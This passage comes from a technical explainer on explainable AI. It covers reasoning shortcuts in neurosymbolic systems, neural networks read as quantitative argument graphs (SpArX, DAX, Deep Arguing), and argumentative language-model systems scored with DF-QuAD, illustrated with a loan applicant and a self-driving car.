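The car's explanations are wrong from the start. When it stops for a pedestrian on a road without traffic lights, it gives a red light as the reason.

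Some shortcuts are even simpler. Manhaeve and colleagues trained DeepProbLog on sets of three images, where the only label was that the first two digits add up to the third. The network quickly learned to call every image a 0, since 0 + 0 = 0. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes the same problem for if-then rules, where a network can satisfy "if there is a pedestrian, stop" by never detecting a pedestrian. Such shortcuts are a particular danger when the rules provide most of the training signal.

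### How often it happens

A network won't necessarily learn one of the 26 shortcuts. To measure how often networks do, Marconato and colleagues trained models on digit addition with every possible pair of digits, and kept 30 nearly perfect models for each of three methods. They found shortcuts in 96.7% of the DeepProbLog models, 82.9% of the models trained with the semantic loss, and all of the Logic Tensor Networks. On another task, where models had to determine whether an odd number of three yes-or-no symbols were true, every model had learned a shortcut.

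These networks processed all their inputs together, so they could mix up the first digit with the second. When Marconato and colleagues made the networks process each input separately, the shortcuts disappeared from both tasks. In the street example, if one part of the network received only the traffic lights and another only the people, only the intended reading of the 27 would remain. But separating lights from people in a real photograph is much harder than separating two images of digits, and usually requires another model, which can also make mistakes.

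Separate processing wasn't enough when the training data were incomplete. In one test the networks saw only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. A network could then confuse even digits with odd ones and still get every sum right. Models trained with the semantic loss had an F1 score of 99.3 for the sums and 0.2 for the digits. (F1 combines the share of a model's detections that are correct with the share of real cases it detects, and 100 is perfect.)

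### Removing the wrong readings

The most direct remedy is to label some of the symbols. If people label the photographs that show only a pedestrian, the network has to represent that situation correctly, which leaves 3 × 3 = 9 readings. Also labelling the photographs that show only a red light leaves three, and labelling those that show both leaves only the intended one. With 21 symbols, there are about two million combinations, too many for people to label.

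Labelling a few of the symbols directly can make networks much more likely to learn their intended meaning. Manhaeve and colleagues trained two networks on pictures of two coins, with labels that only said whether the coins showed the same side. With these labels alone, 11% of 100 runs found the intended meaning of heads and tails, 33% found another meaning that fitted the labels, and the rest failed. Adding ten examples that also labelled one of the coins raised the share that found the intended meaning to 92%.

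Another remedy is to train the network on several tasks that use the same symbols. A network that learns from the correct decisions of both the car and the ambulance has to recognize "red light only" correctly, because it is the only situation in which the car stops and the ambulance goes. The two situations with a pedestrian have the same labels in both tasks, so the network can still read each as either one, which leaves 2 × 2 = 4 readings. All four include a pedestrian whenever there is one, so none would make the ambulance run anyone over.

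An additional task helps only if it rules out the wrong readings. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, consider a training set with only two pairs of digits, 4 with 5 and 3 with 2. A network trained to predict both the sum and whether the first digit is larger than the second can still read 2, 3, 4 and 5 as 1, 4, 3 and 6. Marconato and colleagues say that training on the sum and the product leaves only the correct reading, but this is wrong, because a network that reads every 4 as a 5 and every 5 as a 4 still gets a sum of 9 and a product of 20. Only pairs that share digits, such as 5 with 5 and 5 with 3, would rule out this swap.

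The 2023 experiments by Marconato and colleagues included a task with three pairs of digits and a driving task with real dashboard photographs, 21 symbols and four possible actions. The table gives DeepProbLog's F1 scores. The entropy penalty in some rows pushes the network toward using all its symbols instead of only a few.

| Task and training | Answers | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Even and odd pairs, sums only | 85.1 | 0.1 |
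| Even and odd pairs, with symbol labels | 84.9 | 0.1 |
| Even and odd pairs, with symbol labels and entropy penalty | 91.9 | 88.0 |
| Three pairs, sum only | 68.1 | 0.0 |
| Three pairs, product only | 100.0 | 37.6 |
| Three pairs, sum and product | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Driving, actions only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Driving, with entropy penalty | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| Driving, with symbol labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |

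On the even and odd pairs, symbol labels had no effect on DeepProbLog until the researchers added the entropy penalty. On the driving task, labels improved the symbols considerably but made the actions slightly less accurate, so an engineer who chose the model with the best driving decisions would have chosen one with worse explanations. Even with labels, a score of about 60 is poor, partly because many of the human labels for left turns were wrong.

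Engineers can also look for shortcuts before training. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) describes a program that searches exhaustively for unintended readings and adds constraints until none remain. It shows that ruling out swaps between two symbols may not be enough, because three or more can still exchange meanings in a cycle. This analysis is easier on small puzzles than on real tasks. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) warns that applying a published definition of value symmetries to a real, varied benchmark gives a wrong and unstable number.

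If the network has only swapped its symbols, someone can look at a few labelled examples after training and rename the symbols. Renaming doesn't work if the network uses "red light" for both red lights and pedestrians, since no new name would separate the two.

Systems that learn their own rules can go wrong in even more ways. A network might use "red light" for anything that should stop the car, ignore its other symbol, and learn the rule "stop if there is a red light". Marconato and colleagues call this a *joint* reasoning shortcut in their 2025 overview, and warn that labelling the symbols may correct them without producing the correct rules. The Deep Concept Reasoner has recovered known rules, which is encouraging, but nobody knows the true rule for a loan decision, so there is nothing to compare the learned rule with.

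### Measuring doubt about the symbols

When the shortcuts can't be removed, the next best option is to identify which symbols they affect. The car's decisions don't show whether a given obstacle is a pedestrian or a red light, so a network trained on them should give each a probability of about one half. In practice, these networks tend to be very confident, even about symbols they get wrong.

Part of the reason is that many systems predict each symbol independently. If the network gives "red light" and "pedestrian" 0.5 each, the probability of neither is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the rule gives "stop" a probability of only 0.75. Training penalises this, because the correct answer is to stop, and the penalty falls if the network becomes certain of either symbol. The model ends up with one interpretation "with no evidence to prefer it", as *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic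 inference* (2026) puts it. Marra and colleagues stress that independence is a choice in particular models, and that DeepProbLog's rules can also express dependencies between symbols.

A method called *bears* gets around the problem by training several networks and encouraging their readings to differ. For a photograph of a pedestrian, half of them might output "red light only" and half "pedestrian only". Every network derives "stop", so the average answer is still certain, but the average probability of each symbol is 0.5. All the networks recognise green lights, so confidence in that symbol stays high. Five to ten networks are usually enough. The more recent NeSyDM trains a single network that fills in the symbols step by step, based partly on those already chosen. It matched or outperformed *bears* in tests of how well confidence reflected accuracy.

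People can also use these measures to decide which symbols to label first. But agreement between the networks doesn't prove that a symbol is right, because they may all have learned the same shortcut.

### Where the derivation stops

Suppose the network's symbols have the right meanings and the bank keeps its rules at run time. As with a concept bottleneck, the derivation of Ana's refusal is then faithful to the reasoning over the symbols but doesn't cover how the network produced them, a limit Marra and colleagues note. For example, DeepProbLog can show that 0 + 1 makes 1, but not which pen strokes made the first image look like a 0.

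The same limit applies to proofs about the whole system. Software might prove that a vehicle always stops when the symbol "pedestrian" is true, but if the network outputs "red light" for pedestrians, the vehicle is still dangerous even though the proof is correct.

A shortcut would also affect anyone who challenged the bank. Suppose its policy is to refuse applicants who have missed three repayments or recently lost their job. This policy has the same form as the car's rule, so the same 27 readings fit the bank's past decisions. If the network has swapped the two symbols, a man who has lost his job but always paid on time receives a letter refusing him for missed repayments. He sends in his records, an employee corrects the symbol, and the rule approves the loan. His challenge changed the decision, as the fourth test requires, but the bank has approved someone its policy would refuse.

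## Reading a neural network as a graph of arguments

A rule such as "refuse anyone who has missed three repayments" goes directly from symbols to a decision. People who argue over a loan usually have reasons on both sides, and each reason may have a counterargument. Computational argumentation, a branch of symbolic AI, studies formal ways to settle such disputes. One of its standard structures uses almost the same arithmetic as a neural network. Read as such a structure, the bank's deep network already contains arguments for and against lending to Ana, and engineers only have to make them readable.

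### Arguments without content

The field usually starts from a theory in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995). The theory uses a set of arguments and a record of which ones attack which, and does not depend on the arguments' content.

Suppose the bank's argument *a* is that it should refuse Ana because she missed three repayments. Ana replies with *b*, that the payments failed because of the bank's own error, and the bank answers with *c*, that its payment logs show no error. So *b* attacks *a*, and *c* attacks *b*. Dung calls a set of arguments *admissible* if its members don't attack one another and the set attacks every argument that attacks one of them. The set containing only *a* is not admissible, because nothing in it attacks *b*, but the set containing *a* and *c* is.

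The last argument in a dispute can win without being true. In Dung's example, two people whose countries are at war argue about which government is blocking negotiations, and one wins by calling the other's government terrorist. This counts as a successful defence only because the exchange ends there.

The retrospective *On the acceptability of arguments … 25 years later* gives a medical example in which one argument favours drug D1 because the guidelines prescribe it, and another favours D2 because a recent trial found it more effective. Some experts argue that the trial had too little evidence, and others that it had enough. A debate about vaccination in the same article has the same pattern of attacks, so the two debates have the same graph, and a reader couldn't tell from the graph alone which debate it represents.

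Later researchers added support and numerical strengths to weigh arguments against one another. A *quantitative bipolar argumentation framework*, or argument graph, has four parts, $(\mathcal{A}, \mathrm{Att}, \mathrm{Sup}, \beta)$: a set of arguments, the attacks between them, the supports between them, and a base score $\beta(a)$ between 0 and 1 for each argument. The base score is an argument's strength before any other argument affects it. A formula then raises this strength for supporters and lowers it for attackers.

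### The same arithmetic

Potyka (2020), in *Interpreting Neural Networks as Quantitative Argumentation Frameworks*, gave every link a weight $w$, counted negative links as attacks and positive ones as supports, and computed the strength of an argument $a$ as

$$s_a = \varphi\Big(\ln\frac{\beta(a)}{1-\beta(a)} + \sum_{b} w(b,a)\,s_b\Big)$$

Here $\varphi$ is the logistic curve from Ana's single unit. Suppose an argument has a base score of 0.5, a supporter of strength 0.8 with a weight of 2, and an attacker of strength 0.6 with a weight of −1. The logarithm of 0.5/0.5 is 0, so the sum is 0 + 1.6 − 0.6 = 1, and the argument's strength is 0.73. Without the attacker, the sum is 1.6 and the strength is 0.83.

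This is the formula for a unit with a logistic activation function, in different notation:

| Neural network | Argument graph |
|---|---|
| Unit | Argument |
| Positive weight | Support |
| Negative weight | Attack |
| Bias $b$ | Base score $\varphi(b)$ |
| Activation | Strength |

The original single unit that scored Ana had a bias of 0.2, which becomes a base score of 0.55. Her income supports the conclusion that the bank should lend to her, and her debt and missed repayments attack it. Strengths must lie between 0 and 1, so we divide each input by 10 and multiply its weight by 10, which changes nothing else. The conclusion's final strength is 0.25, the same score the unit gave her.

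Potyka's translation turns a neural network into a graph of arguments that computes the same outputs. If all the links run forwards, one pass from inputs to outputs gives every argument its final strength. Argument graphs can also contain cycles, as when the arguments for buying and for selling a stock attack each other. The strengths then have to be recalculated repeatedly until they settle. Potyka proves that they will settle if the largest weight times the largest number of links into any argument is below 4. In a graph with weights of 0.7 and six links into each argument, where this product is 4.2, the strengths ended up switching between two states.

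Researchers had already listed properties that a sensible formula for weighing arguments should have. For example, an extra attacker should never strengthen an argument, and an attacker and a supporter of equal strength should cancel out. Potyka checked the network formula against 14 such properties. It satisfied all of them except when an argument's base score is exactly 0 or 1, in which case the argument's strength can never change. Two of three formulas designed for debates did worse.

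This result is surprising, but the properties only concern how strengths combine. They would also hold for a graph in which an irrelevant fact, such as an applicant's star sign, supported a loan.

### What a unit asserts

Dung left out the content of arguments that people had already put into words, but a network's hidden units have no such content. If an engineer says that unit 212 attacks the conclusion that Ana will repay, this only means that a weight is negative, and nobody can object to the unit without knowing what claim it represents.

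Base scores are also a problem. Kim and Lee (2025), in *ILLC*, point out that a base score is supposed to be the strength an argument has in advance, while a network starts from random values. Training then adjusts the biases along with the network's other parameters. Ana's 0.55 doesn't mean that anyone judged applicants to be slightly creditworthy in general.

The graphs can also be very large. If the bank's network has 30 inputs, two hidden layers of 50 units and one output, its graph has 4,050 attacks and supports. Potyka grants that the size and density of such graphs make them hard to understand, and sees more promise in starting with the graph. People could draw a small graph of arguments they understand, and back-propagation could learn its weights and base scores from data. Language models can also write the arguments in words, and a formula can then weigh them.

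Others have tried to make the network's own graph readable, which means giving up some of its exactness. In *Argumentative XAI*, Čyras, Rago and colleagues (2021) distinguish complete explanations, which represent the whole model, from approximate ones, which represent part of it or simplify it.

### Word clouds for hidden units

Albini, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Argumentative Explanations*, proposed an approximate method called DAX. It selects some of a network's units, identifies which units support or attack others, and attaches something readable to each unit.

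In the main DAX example, a network sorts news articles into four topics. It has 20 filters between its 150 input words and its output, and each filter is a unit that looks for short sequences of words. DAX uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output's score backwards through the network, dividing each unit's share among the units that fed into it. A unit with a positive share is a supporter and a unit with a negative share is an attacker, and the size of the share is how strongly the unit supports or attacks. An argument's strength is the total for its supporters minus the total for its attackers.

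For one business article, this produced a graph of 73 arguments. Albini and colleagues show users only the strongest few, and they admit that the filters among them are "basically 'black-boxes'". They therefore display each filter as a word cloud of the phrases that activated it most in the training texts. A user can click on a cloud to see which words in the article supported or attacked that filter. For a network that recognises photographs, the full graph had up to 1,472,224 arguments, and users saw 8 of its 512 filters.

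Albini and colleagues also give a good reason to look at hidden units. They made small changes to inputs, for example by translating texts into French and back, and kept the cases where the predicted probability changed by less than 5%. The activations of the hidden units still differed by 19% to 41% on average, depending on the task. A network can therefore compute nearly the same output from nearly the same input in different ways, which an explanation that only links inputs to outputs would miss. DAX's strengths also differed in these cases, but this is weak evidence that they are faithful, because DAX computes them from the activations.

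They then tested DAX for news articles on 72 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, most of whom had no experience with language processing.

- Asked which topic went with a word cloud, people chose one that the filter strongly supported 97% of the time.
- Asked which of four phrases best matched a cloud, they agreed with the network 65.5% of the time, against 25% for guessing.
- Shown only the strongest supporter and attacker, without the article, they identified the right topic in over 80% of cases.

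People also rated DAX as giving more insight into the network than SHAP and another popular method, LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs for inputs similar to the one being explained. DAX inspired significantly more trust than SHAP, but not significantly more than LIME.

The study shows that people can read the word clouds, but it used only articles that the network had classified with more than 95% confidence, and the tasks with right answers relied on correct predictions. Ana would want to know whether such an explanation helps people notice a mistake. A word cloud can also mislead like a name from concept induction, because something other than the words shown may have activated the filter in a given article.

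### Merging units that behave alike

Ayoobi, Potyka and Toni (2023), in *SpArX*, shrink the network before translating it. Their method runs a set of examples through the network and compares hidden units in the same layer by their activations. The distance between units $i$ and $j$ is

$$\delta(i,j) = \sqrt{\sum_x \big(O_x(i) - O_x(j)\big)^2}$$

where $O_x(i)$ is the activation of unit $i$ for example $x$. A clustering algorithm groups units that are close together, and SpArX replaces each group with a single unit. The new unit's bias is the average for the group, and the link from group $C$ to group $D$ gets the weight

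$$W(C,D) = \sum_{i \in C}\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{j \in D} w(i,j)$$

In other words, SpArX averages the weights that lead into a group and adds up those that lead out.

SpArX works well on a small network for the "exclusive or" function, whose output should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Of the network's four hidden units, two are active only for the input (0, 1) and two only for (1, 0). SpArX merges each pair, and the resulting graph has two arguments for the output that together make up the exact rule: only the second input is on, or only the first is on.

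Merging units usually changes the network's output. Suppose two ReLU units without biases in the bank's network respond to missed repayments. Their incoming weights are 1.0 and 1.4, and their outgoing weights are −0.6 and −0.8. For an input of 1, they contribute −0.6 − 1.12 = −1.72 to the score. The merged unit has an incoming weight of 1.2 and an outgoing weight of −1.4, so it contributes −1.68.

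Ayoobi and colleagues measure two kinds of error. *Input-output unfaithfulness* adds up the squared differences between the outputs of the original and merged networks, here 0.04² = 0.0016 if the output is just this sum. *Structural unfaithfulness* also compares every hidden unit with the merged unit that replaced it:

$$\sum_x \sum_C \sum_{i \in C}\big(O_x(i) - O'_x(C)\big)^2$$

Here $O'$ is the activation in the merged network, and each output is its own group. The original activations were 1.0 and 1.4 and the merged one is 1.2, so the total is 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.0016 = 0.0816. The structural measure is therefore closer to faithfulness, the third of the four tests, while the input-output measure is a form of fidelity.

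On breast cancer data, with 80% of the hidden units merged away, SpArX had a structural unfaithfulness of 2.34, compared with 116.20 for HAP, a pruning method that deletes the parameters that matter least. This comparison is somewhat unfair to HAP, because engineers normally retrain a network after pruning it, and because SpArX groups units by the same activations used to calculate structural unfaithfulness. The comparison with LIME is more informative. For explanations of single cases in the same data, SpArX had an input-output unfaithfulness of 0.016 and LIME had 0.162.

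The merged graphs can be small enough to read. Ayoobi and colleagues trained a network with 20 hidden units on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, to predict who would reoffend within two years. Merging left three hidden units, and the reduced network matched the original's predictions about 95% of the time. One of the three units supported "will reoffend" and was itself supported only by the feature "is_violent_recid_Yes". Ayoobi and colleagues note that everyone in the data with this feature did reoffend, and they present the link as something the network has learned. A more likely explanation is that the feature already contains the answer, since anyone listed as a violent reoffender has reoffended. This is useful for an inspector to know, and they would probably have missed it among the links of the original network.

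Fewer groups make a graph easier to read but less accurate, and errors build up from layer to layer. Kim and Lee reduce this build-up by merging one layer at a time and recomputing the activations before the next merge. In a network with 20 hidden layers of 100 units, this lowered input-output unfaithfulness from 0.0131 to 0.0104. They call this a 26% improvement, but it is a reduction of about 21%. Structural unfaithfulness fell by only 6%. Ayoobi and colleagues left studies with human users to future work.

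### Which links survive

SpArX improves on a list of important inputs by showing the route from inputs to output. In *On the Impact of Sparsification on Quantitative Argumentative Explanations in Neural Networks*, Peacock, Mansi and colleagues (2025) tested whether merging preserves that route. They scored the importance of every argument and link in the original graph, averaged the scores within each merged group, and compared these averages with scores from the merged graph.

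An argument's score measures how much the conclusion's strength would change if the argument's base score changed slightly. A link's score is its Shapley value, which is its average effect on the conclusion's strength over every possible order of adding the links. In the earlier example, the conclusion starts at 0.5. Adding the support raises the conclusion's strength by 0.33 if the support comes first and by 0.38 if it comes after the attack, so the support scores about 0.35. The same calculation gives the attack a score of −0.12. The two scores add up to the rise from 0.5 to 0.73.

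Merging mostly preserved the arguments' scores. Across four datasets, the scores after merging had a correlation of at least 0.78 with the original scores. When SpArX removed half of the hidden units, between 64% and 73% of the ten most important arguments stayed in the top ten.

The scores for links did much worse. Only 23% to 62% of the top ten links stayed in the top ten, depending on the dataset and the amount of merging. On average, a link's rank changed by about 30%. If that is a share of the whole ranking, it is close to the 33% expected from random shuffling. The scores themselves still had correlations of around 0.8, which Peacock and colleagues admit seems to contradict this. They also had to use tiny networks, with at most ten units per layer, because Shapley values take so long to compute.

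If these results hold for larger networks, a merged graph identifies fairly well which considerations mattered but poorly represents how they led to the conclusion. In Ana's case, the bank might correctly list missed repayments as important, yet show them attacking the loan through a path that has little weight in the original network.

Peacock and colleagues also studied *contestability explanations*, which state how the weights would have to change for the conclusion to reach a desired strength. They computed the changes on the merged graph and divided each new weight equally among the original links. This produced the desired strength in the original network in only 2% to 21% of cases, though it usually brought the strength closer. The new weights were also a better starting point for finding a solution that worked in the original network, which often cut computing time by more than half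 on larger networks.

Contestability in this sense differs from the fourth test. Ana wants to challenge a premise about herself, such as the number of repayments she missed. Changing the weights would also alter how the bank treats other applicants. The fact that some set of weights would approve her is no reason to think the bank should.

### Training examples as arguments

In *Deep Arguing*, Gould and Toni (2026) point out that reading a network's units as arguments doesn't turn them into meaningful concepts. Their system instead uses training examples, which people can inspect, as arguments. Each example supports its own label and attacks examples with other labels. The system uses this graph to make the prediction, not to describe a finished network.

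1. A clustering algorithm picks a few typical training examples for each label, five in the experiments.
2. A neural network gives each example a base score, and another decides how *exceptional* each example is compared with every other.
3. More exceptional examples support or attack less exceptional ones. The system weakens links that skip over a suitable example in between.
4. A new case attacks the stored examples that are irrelevant to it, meaning those that it doesn't exceed in exceptionality.
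5. Each label has a target argument, and the label whose target ends up strongest is the prediction.

Suppose the bank's stored examples include Carla, whom it refused after three missed repayments, and Dario, whom it approved because its own error caused his three. Both cases have a base score of 1. The system rates Dario as more exceptional, so his case attacks Carla's with a weight of −0.9, and Carla's case attacks "approve". A new applicant with three ordinary missed repayments ranks above Carla but not above Dario. The applicant's case therefore attacks Dario's and reduces its strength to 0, which leaves Carla's at full strength. If Ana's file shows a bank error and she ranks above both, Dario's case keeps its full strength and reduces Carla's to 1 − 0.9 = 0.1.

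This gives the bank something like Toulmin's rebuttal, and nobody had to write it as a rule. It also resembles the way lawyers argue from precedent. But the data have to record why payments failed, because the system cannot use background knowledge.

Back-propagation trains the networks through the whole graph. The table shows F1 scores averaged over five runs, with a decision tree for comparison on tabular data.

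| Data | Deep Arguing | Ordinary network | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 78.8 | 79.0 | 78.1 |
| Bank marketing | 76.8 | 77.4 | 72.3 |
| Chess endgames | 75.9 | 82.4 | 56.5 |
| Forest cover | 67.1 | 67.3 | 54.2 |
| Brain tumours | 82.3 | 81.4 | 82.0 |
| Particle physics | 76.7 | 77.9 | 70.4 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 84.0 | 82.7 | – |
| Handwritten digits | 96.3 | 93.5 | – |
| Clothing photographs | 84.8 | 81.4 | – |

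Deep Arguing was clearly worse than the ordinary network only on chess. Its lead on digits and clothing means little, because the ordinary networks' scores varied by about five points between runs, and 93.5 is a poor result for handwritten digits. On income and brain tumours, a decision tree did about as well as either method, and people can read the questions in a tree.

### Why one case outranks another

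Everything in such a graph depends on exceptionality. To compare examples $i$ and $j$, a network $f$ converts each into a list of $d$ numbers, and the system computes

$$w(i,j) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{1}{d}\sum_{l=1}^{d}\big[2\,\varphi\big(\alpha\,(f_l(x_i) - f_l(x_j))\big) - 1\big]\Big)$$

The constant $\alpha$ is large, so each term is close to 1 if example $i$ has the larger number and close to −1 if it has the smaller one. If $i$ is larger on three numbers out of four, its exceptionality over $j$ is (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5. The average for $j$ over $i$ is −0.5, which ReLU turns into 0, so two examples can never attack each other. Training also pushes every stored example to count as more exceptional than the average of them all.

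The lists contained 64 or 128 numbers in the experiments, and none of the numbers has a name. In one example from Gould and Toni, the system classified a new photograph of a ship. The photograph attacked all but one of the stored trucks as irrelevant, but only one of the stored ships, which was photographed from above. Because no truck attacked a ship, Gould and Toni conclude that the system had learned to treat ships as more exceptional than trucks. They don't say what makes a ship more exceptional, and the photographs don't show it.

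The argument graph may also have contributed little to classifying these photographs. Gould and Toni first trained a large image network to classify them, then removed its last layer and froze the rest. The graph used the features this network produced, from which a single simple layer could already predict the label. If the network had recognised ships by the water around them, the graph would not reveal this, because it would still contain only pictures of ships and trucks.

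Gould and Toni call these explanations faithful, and the full graph does produce the prediction. A stored example is also easier to recognise than a hidden unit. But "Dario's case defeats Carla's" leaves out how the two cases differ, which Ana would need to know to dispute the argument. An employee who compared the two files would notice the bank's error and assume it was the reason, but the network might have ranked Dario higher because of his postcode. To find out, an engineer would have to change the facts in Dario's file one at a time, as with unit 212.

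## Letting a language model write arguments and a formal rule decide

Hidden units and stored cases work poorly as arguments because neither states a reason that Ana could dispute. A language model can write reasons in plain words, but its decision may not depend on them. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024) address this in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* with a type of system they call an ArgLLM. The model writes arguments for and against a claim and rates them, and a fixed formula computes the verdict from the ratings.

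### Two ratings and a formula

Suppose the bank gives an ArgLLM the claim "Ana is too risky to lend to".

1. The model writes one short argument for the claim and one against it, unless it finds no convincing one. Here the supporter is that Ana missed three repayments in the past year, and the attacker is that she earns more in a year than she owes.
2. The model rates its confidence that each argument is correct and makes a compelling case. It gives the supporter 0.85 and the attacker 0.70.
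3. The claim gets a starting score, which is either a neutral 0.5 or the model's own rating of the claim.
4. A formula called DF-QuAD combines these numbers. If the result is above 0.5, the system labels the claim true.

The claim and its arguments form a small argument graph, with the ratings as base scores. DF-QuAD first combines the strengths $v_1, \dots, v_n$ of all the arguments on one side:

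$$F(v_1, \dots, v_n) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1 - v_i)$$

A side with no arguments gets 0. If $v_s$ is the combined strength of the supporters, $v_a$ that of the attackers and $v_0$ the starting score, the claim's final strength is

$$\sigma = \begin{cases} v_0 + (1 - v_0)(v_s - v_a) & \text{if } v_s \ge v_a \\ v_0 - v_0\,(v_a - v_s) & \text{if } v_s < v_a \end{cases}$$

With a neutral starting value of 0.5, the two arguments in Ana's case give 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.575. The claim counts as true, so the bank refuses her the loan. She then proves that one of the three repayments failed because of the bank's own error, and an employee lowers the supporting argument's score to 0.60. The result is now 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.45, so the claim counts as false and Ana gets the loan.

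The employee could also keep the 0.85 and add Ana's objection as an attacker of the supporter. If the objection were rated 0.4, it would reduce the supporter to 0.85 − 0.85 × 0.4 = 0.51 and the claim to 0.405. Her objection would serve as a rebuttal in Toulmin's sense. Freedman and colleagues also tested graphs with this second layer, in which the model writes a supporter and an attacker for each of the first two arguments.

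With one argument on each side and a neutral start, the formula only compares the two ratings, and the claim is judged true exactly when the supporting argument has the higher one. Freedman and colleagues also tried a second formula, quadratic energy, which adds strengths instead of multiplying them. In this setting it makes the same comparison, so the two formulas had the same accuracy for every model and every set of claims.

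### What a challenge is guaranteed to do

Freedman and colleagues prove that DF-QuAD has two properties. They call an argument *pro* if the path from it to the claim contains an even number of attacks, and *con* if the number is odd, so an attacker of an attacker is pro. *Base score contestability* means that raising the rating of a pro argument never lowers the claim's final strength, and raising the rating of a con argument never increases it. *Argument relation contestability* means that adding a pro argument never lowers the claim's final strength, and adding a con argument never increases it.

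Both properties guarantee only that the strength doesn't move the wrong way, so it may not move at all. Suppose the claim about Ana has a second supporter with a rating of 1. The product in the formula is then 0, and the supporters' combined strength is 1 whatever rating the missed repayments have. Ana could disprove them completely without changing the result. Freedman and colleagues state that quadratic energy satisfies a strict version, in which the strength has to move, but that version needs exceptions because an argument that already has a rating of 0 can't get weaker when attacked.

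The strength can change without changing the verdict. Lowering Ana's supporter to 0.75 gives a strength of 0.525, which is still a refusal. The properties also hold whether or not the challenge is justified, so an employee who disliked Ana could raise a rating with equally predictable results. Still, these properties guarantee more than a language model's written reasoning can.

Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2025), in *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation*, calculate how a graph's weights would have to change to give a desired result, as the contestability explanations for neural networks do. They tested the method only on synthetic graphs. In their film recommendation example, the weights can stand for a viewer's taste, so adjusting them makes more sense than it would for a loan decision.

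### Where the accuracy came from

Freedman and colleagues tested ArgLLMs on three sets of 500 claims, half of them true. One set dealt with common misconceptions, one required several steps of reasoning, and one came from medical exams. They used Mistral, Mixtral, two versions of Gemma, Llama 3, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o mini, and added GPT-4o for the medical claims. All these models date from 2024 or earlier. For comparison, they asked each model directly whether a claim was true, asked for its confidence in the claim, or had it reason step by step first.

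The table gives a selection of the results. Both ArgLLM columns are for graphs with one supporter and one attacker.

| Model and claims | Direct answer | Confidence in claim | Step by step | ArgLLM, neutral start | ArgLLM, claim also rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral, misconceptions | 77% | 77% | 76% | 72% | 81% |
| GPT-4o mini, misconceptions | 78% | 79% | 79% | 74% | 81% |
| GPT-4o mini, several steps | 77% | 74% | 75% | 66% | 74% |
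| GPT-4o mini, medical | 74% | 71% | 72% | 62% | 71% |
| GPT-4o, medical | 85% | 82% | 85% | 74% | 83% |

Freedman and colleagues conclude that ArgLLMs perform about as well as step-by-step reasoning. The last column supports this, but there the model also rates its confidence in the claim itself. On medical claims, GPT-4o was 74% accurate when the two arguments alone decided, 83% when it also rated the claim, and 85% when it answered directly. Using only its rating of the claim, without any arguments, gave 82%. The arguments therefore added one percentage point, or about five claims out of 500, and much of the accuracy came from a rating that no argument explained.

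The formula lets this judgement dominate. If the model rates a claim at 0.9, the attacker's rating has to exceed the supporter's by more than 0.44 for the claim to be judged false. The study's main example is the claim that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain. Its supporter and attacker have the same ratings as Ana's, 0.85 and 0.70, but the claim's final strength is 0.75. For DF-QuAD to give that result, the model must have rated the claim itself at about 0.71, so the two arguments added only about 0.04.

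A newer model showed a similar gap. Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash 2,186 questions about the outcomes of real debates, such as whether the petitioner won a case in the US Supreme Court. The model answered 74.4% correctly when asked directly, but an ArgLLM built on it answered only 65.7% correctly. They tested only the ArgLLM version with a neutral start, which was usually the weaker one in the original study.

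In their own system, the model writes arguments from the viewpoint of each person who spoke in the debate, and a second model supplies the starting score. The system was right 78.4% of the time, compared with 77.0% for the second model alone and 74.8% for the system with a neutral starting score. The arguments helped most when the second model was unsure. When it was at least 80% confident, they corrected 25 of its mistakes and introduced 33 new ones.

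### The same argument three times

One model may miss arguments that another would find. *MArgE* (Ng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3 Mini), each of which wrote up to three arguments for or against a claim. GPT-4o mini rated the arguments, and DF-QuAD combined them in one graph. In one example, GPT-4o mini rated two apparently made-up arguments at 0.05, so they had little effect on the result.

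Ng and colleagues used the same three kinds of claim. The best version of MArgE was right on 83.7% of the misconceptions, 80.4% of the claims that needed several steps and 73.3% of the medical claims, compared with 80.2%, 79.4% and 76.0% for GPT-4o mini on its own. Again, these MArgE results depend on a rating of the claim itself. Adding that rating raised accuracy by an average of 13.3 percentage points across all versions, far more than any other choice they tested.

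Using several models can also count the same point more than once, because DF-QuAD treats every argument as a separate consideration. Suppose all three models write that Ana missed three repayments, and each version gets a rating of 0.6. Their combined strength is 1 − 0.4³ = 0.936, which is more than that of a single argument rated 0.9. Ng and colleagues offer an option that merges arguments with similar meanings. Without it, Ana would have to respond to the same point three times, but merging reduced accuracy by 0.8 points on average, so an engineer who cared only about accuracy would leave it off.

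### Arguments from documents

The models in these systems wrote arguments from what they had learned in training, and gave no source that anyone could check. ArgRAG, a system by Zhu and colleagues, uses retrieved documents instead. As Han and colleagues describe it, each passage becomes an argument, and a language model labels which passages support or contradict the claim and one another. The claim and the passages all start with a strength of 0.5, and a formula called quadratic energy computes the verdict. It adds up the strengths of the passages that support the claim and subtracts those of the passages that contradict it to get $E$. It then moves the claim's strength a fraction $E^2/(1+E^2)$ of the way towards 1, or towards 0 if $E$ is negative. If two passages support a claim, one contradicts it, and no passage supports or contradicts another, $E$ is 0.5 and the claim ends up at 0.6.

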